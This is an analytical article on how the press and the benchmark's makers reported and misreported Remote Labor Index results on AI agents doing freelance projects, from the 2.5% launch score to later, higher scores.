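Bing Liu, Scale AI's director of research, gave Tech Brew three reasons for the failures: complex tools, ambiguous briefs and long tasks. Trouble with complex tools fits the rejected work well. Ambiguous briefs are a less likely cause, because the study's reviewers had checked that each brief and its files were sufficient to do the job. The July 2026 results cast doubt on task length as a cause, because agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer.

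### Overstatements that began with the makers

Scale AI overstated the result before reporters did. In its announcement, it wrote that the "fear of imminent, widespread automation is not supported by the data", but the only evidence it gave for this was the 97.5% failure rate. That rate measures how good agents are, and whether automation is imminent also depends on how quickly they improve.

Mazeika and colleagues found that newer models generally had higher Elo ratings than older ones, and took this as a sign of steady improvement. But all the agents came from a short period, and Manus had the highest rating even though it had done most of its projects before several of the others existed. Nobody could have reliably estimated the pace of improvement from these ratings, either to predict the later jump or to rule it out.

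Scale AI also concluded that the immediate effect would be augmentation, meaning AI would help workers rather than replace them. RLI provides no evidence for this, because no human worked with the agents, though it may have been a sensible guess.

The Center for AI Safety told its newsletter readers that AI couldn't automate "most economically valuable work", though it also reported signs of steady improvement. That claim is broader than what RLI tests, because much valuable work isn't done on a computer and the benchmark leaves out large parts of the work that is.

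The placement of the study's limitations may also have misled reporters. The main text notes that RLI leaves out work with clients and teams, so even an AI with a perfect score might do worse than people on those kinds of work. The exclusion of writing appears only in an appendix, with the full list of exclusion rules. A reporter who read only the main text would have learned that the benchmark leaves out some hard work, but not that it also leaves out work AI could already do.

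### Claims that don't match the study

United Nations University's post *Beyond the Hype* wrongly argues that "The 2.5% success rate is for the easy stuff." It says the benchmark's makers left out customer service, project management and anything with live human contact because such work is even harder to automate.

The makers' actual reason was that a benchmark has to compare agents on the same project, which is difficult if a client answers one agent's questions differently from another's. The post also didn't mention that the makers had excluded writing, which removed some of the easiest work.

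The post's subheading, that agents "fail at 97% of real remote work tasks", is another common overstatement. An undated article on Austin County News Online went further, with a headline that AI fails 97.5% of the time and is nowhere near replacing human workers. The 97.5% figure is one agent's failure rate on 240 selected projects. It isn't a failure rate for remote work in general, and it applies even less to office work, on which models did far better in GDPval.

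Landymore also made a smaller error, writing that the agents made $1,810 out of a possible $143,991. The study, Scale AI's announcement and Tech Brew all give $1,720 for Manus. Landymore was following Wired's coverage and may have copied the figure from there. None of these sources explains the $90 difference.

The other figures rule out two explanations for the $90 difference. If the makers had corrected the price of one project, the total of $143,991 should also have changed, but Landymore gives the same total as the study. If they had struck one project from Manus's successes, Manus would originally have completed seven, or 2.9%, but Landymore gives 2.5%. The makers rechecked every accepted deliverable, so they could have counted a slightly different set of six projects in an early draft. A copying error is just as possible. The difference is less than 0.1% of the total.

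Errors about how the tests worked do more harm, because they lead to wrong explanations of the gap. Windfall Trust wrote that models approached parity on GDPval only with detailed instructions, multiple attempts and human review time. Detailed instructions did help, but the 47.6% result didn't depend on multiple attempts or human review time. OpenAI used those only in a separate experiment and in its estimates of savings.

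Several other statements need smaller corrections.

| Statement | Source | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Raters preferred Claude Opus 4.1 in 47% of cases | Windfall Trust | The 47.6% includes ties |
| $143,991 in freelance payment was on offer to the agents | Tech Brew | This is what the human versions cost, and nobody paid the agents |
| Older models trailed behind Manus | United Nations University | Four of the five others came out after Manus had done most of its projects |
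| All 240 projects came from Upwork | 新智元 | About one in seven came from elsewhere |

### The 2.5% in 2026

In January 2026, The Washington Post (2026) reported the 2.5% completion rate and quoted Jason Hausenloy, one of the study's researchers, as saying that current models were "not close to being able to automate real jobs in the economy". It noted that the results dated from October, when the team had tested the best systems available. In February, the best score was still only about 4%.

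Slashdot's *AI Fails at Most Remote Work, Researchers Find* brought the report to a technology audience. The passage it quoted from the Post contrasted the result with predictions that computers alone would soon do many kinds of human work, without naming who had made them. It also cited a survey by Bentley University and Gallup in which about three quarters of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade. As with Amodei's forecast, a low score in 2025 doesn't contradict an expectation about the next ten years.

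Other pieces gave the figure in the present tense. MindStudio's *What Is the Remote Labor Index?*, an undated company blog post, has a subtitle about why agents "Complete Only 2.5% of Real Freelance Work". A reader who finds it in late 2026 could easily mistake 2.5% for the current score, which is more than 16 times as high.

On June 16, 2026, *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026), an article for human resources managers, reported that even the most advanced agents still completed less than 5% of projects and that the number had "barely moved" since launch. Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI, one of the study's researchers, told Dunham that the scores were still "in this very low region" after six months.

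This was true of the published scores, which Claude Opus 4.6 led with 4.17%. But OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in April, and its score wasn't on the leaderboard yet. The testers had already run Claude Fable 5 on 218 projects by June 12, when the US government restricted access to it. Human evaluators may not have finished judging that work when Sehwag spoke to Dunham. Within a month, the best published score was about 16%.

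The flat trend that Dunham described was therefore partly a delay in publishing results. The delay also weakens the advice in the article. Sehwag urged companies to base decisions on existing proof rather than projections, and to use agents as assistants whose work a person reviews. Reviewing the work was good advice at any of these scores. But a company that planned the next year's staffing around "less than five percent" would also have been implicitly projecting that the score would stay there.

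Dunham contrasted the low score with a Salesforce survey of 200 heads of human resources, 89% of whom believed that AI agents would help them move employees into new roles. They expected to redeploy about 23% of the workforce. Since they planned to reassign people rather than dismiss them, Dunham used RLI more against enthusiasm for agents in general than against a claim of job replacement.

### A change of tone in July

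When the Center for AI Safety published the new scores in July, reporters began to write about the speed of improvement. The Decoder's headline gave both the new score, 16%, and the score from eight months earlier, 2.5%. Its article included most of the important caveats: Fable 5's score covered only 218 projects, the model's work on all three of the center's examples would still have failed, and one newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, had scored 1.25%.

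The Center for AI Safety wrote in its announcement that the best score had "more than quadrupled in under eight months", and The Decoder, Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI* and 新智元 all repeated the phrase. But a rise from 2.5% to 16.1% is more than sixfold. The two publications were also a little over eight months apart, though the center may have been counting to the date when it ran the models.

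Some later coverage exaggerated the agents' abilities instead. Inbenta's *AI Agents Now Automate 1 in 6 Freelance Jobs* (2026), a post by a company that sells automated customer service, treated a score on 240 selected projects as a share of the freelance market. The claim that AI "fails at 97% of remote work" makes the same error with the failure rate. 新智元's headline claimed that Fable 5 could earn 2.5 times as much money as GPT-5.5. That ratio is correct for the number of accepted projects, but those projects could differ greatly in price. Fable 5 also had three times the budget per project, which the article did mention.

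Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose model had the top score, asked, "What happens to online employment when this reaches 80%?" Hardly anyone had raised that question in October. He accepted that people would invent new kinds of work and use AI to become more productive, but he bet that AI would gain economically useful abilities faster than people could find things they still did better. He expected companies with few or no human workers to take over parts of the economy.

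RLI can measure only one side of that race. Its 240 projects are fixed, so the score rises as agents improve but can't reflect new work that people find. Mazeika and colleagues had made an argument that supports Clark's side. Calculators replaced people whose job was arithmetic, but couldn't do the jobs those people moved to. An AI that could do all current remote work, without having been trained narrowly on those tasks, would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs too. This argument depends on AI getting close to that level, and a score of 16% was still far from it.

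Yanakiev (2026) avoided presenting an outdated score as current by giving both the launch figure of 2.5% and the top score of 15.80% that he read from the leaderboard on September 7. He correctly described the later score as about six times higher and noted that agents still failed five out of six projects. He advised freelancers to sell work that an agent does under their supervision rather than compete with agents.

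Two months later, the completion rate reached 41.3%. News outlets seem to have paid much less attention to this jump than to the original 2.5%, perhaps because it appeared as one row in Anthropic's comparison table for a new model, without the sample projects that had accompanied the July results. Hinchcliffe's article *The Looming Labor Cliff* did cover it. In about a year, the tone had moved a long way from "nowhere near replacing human workers", although the benchmark still measured the same 240 projects and didn't count jobs.
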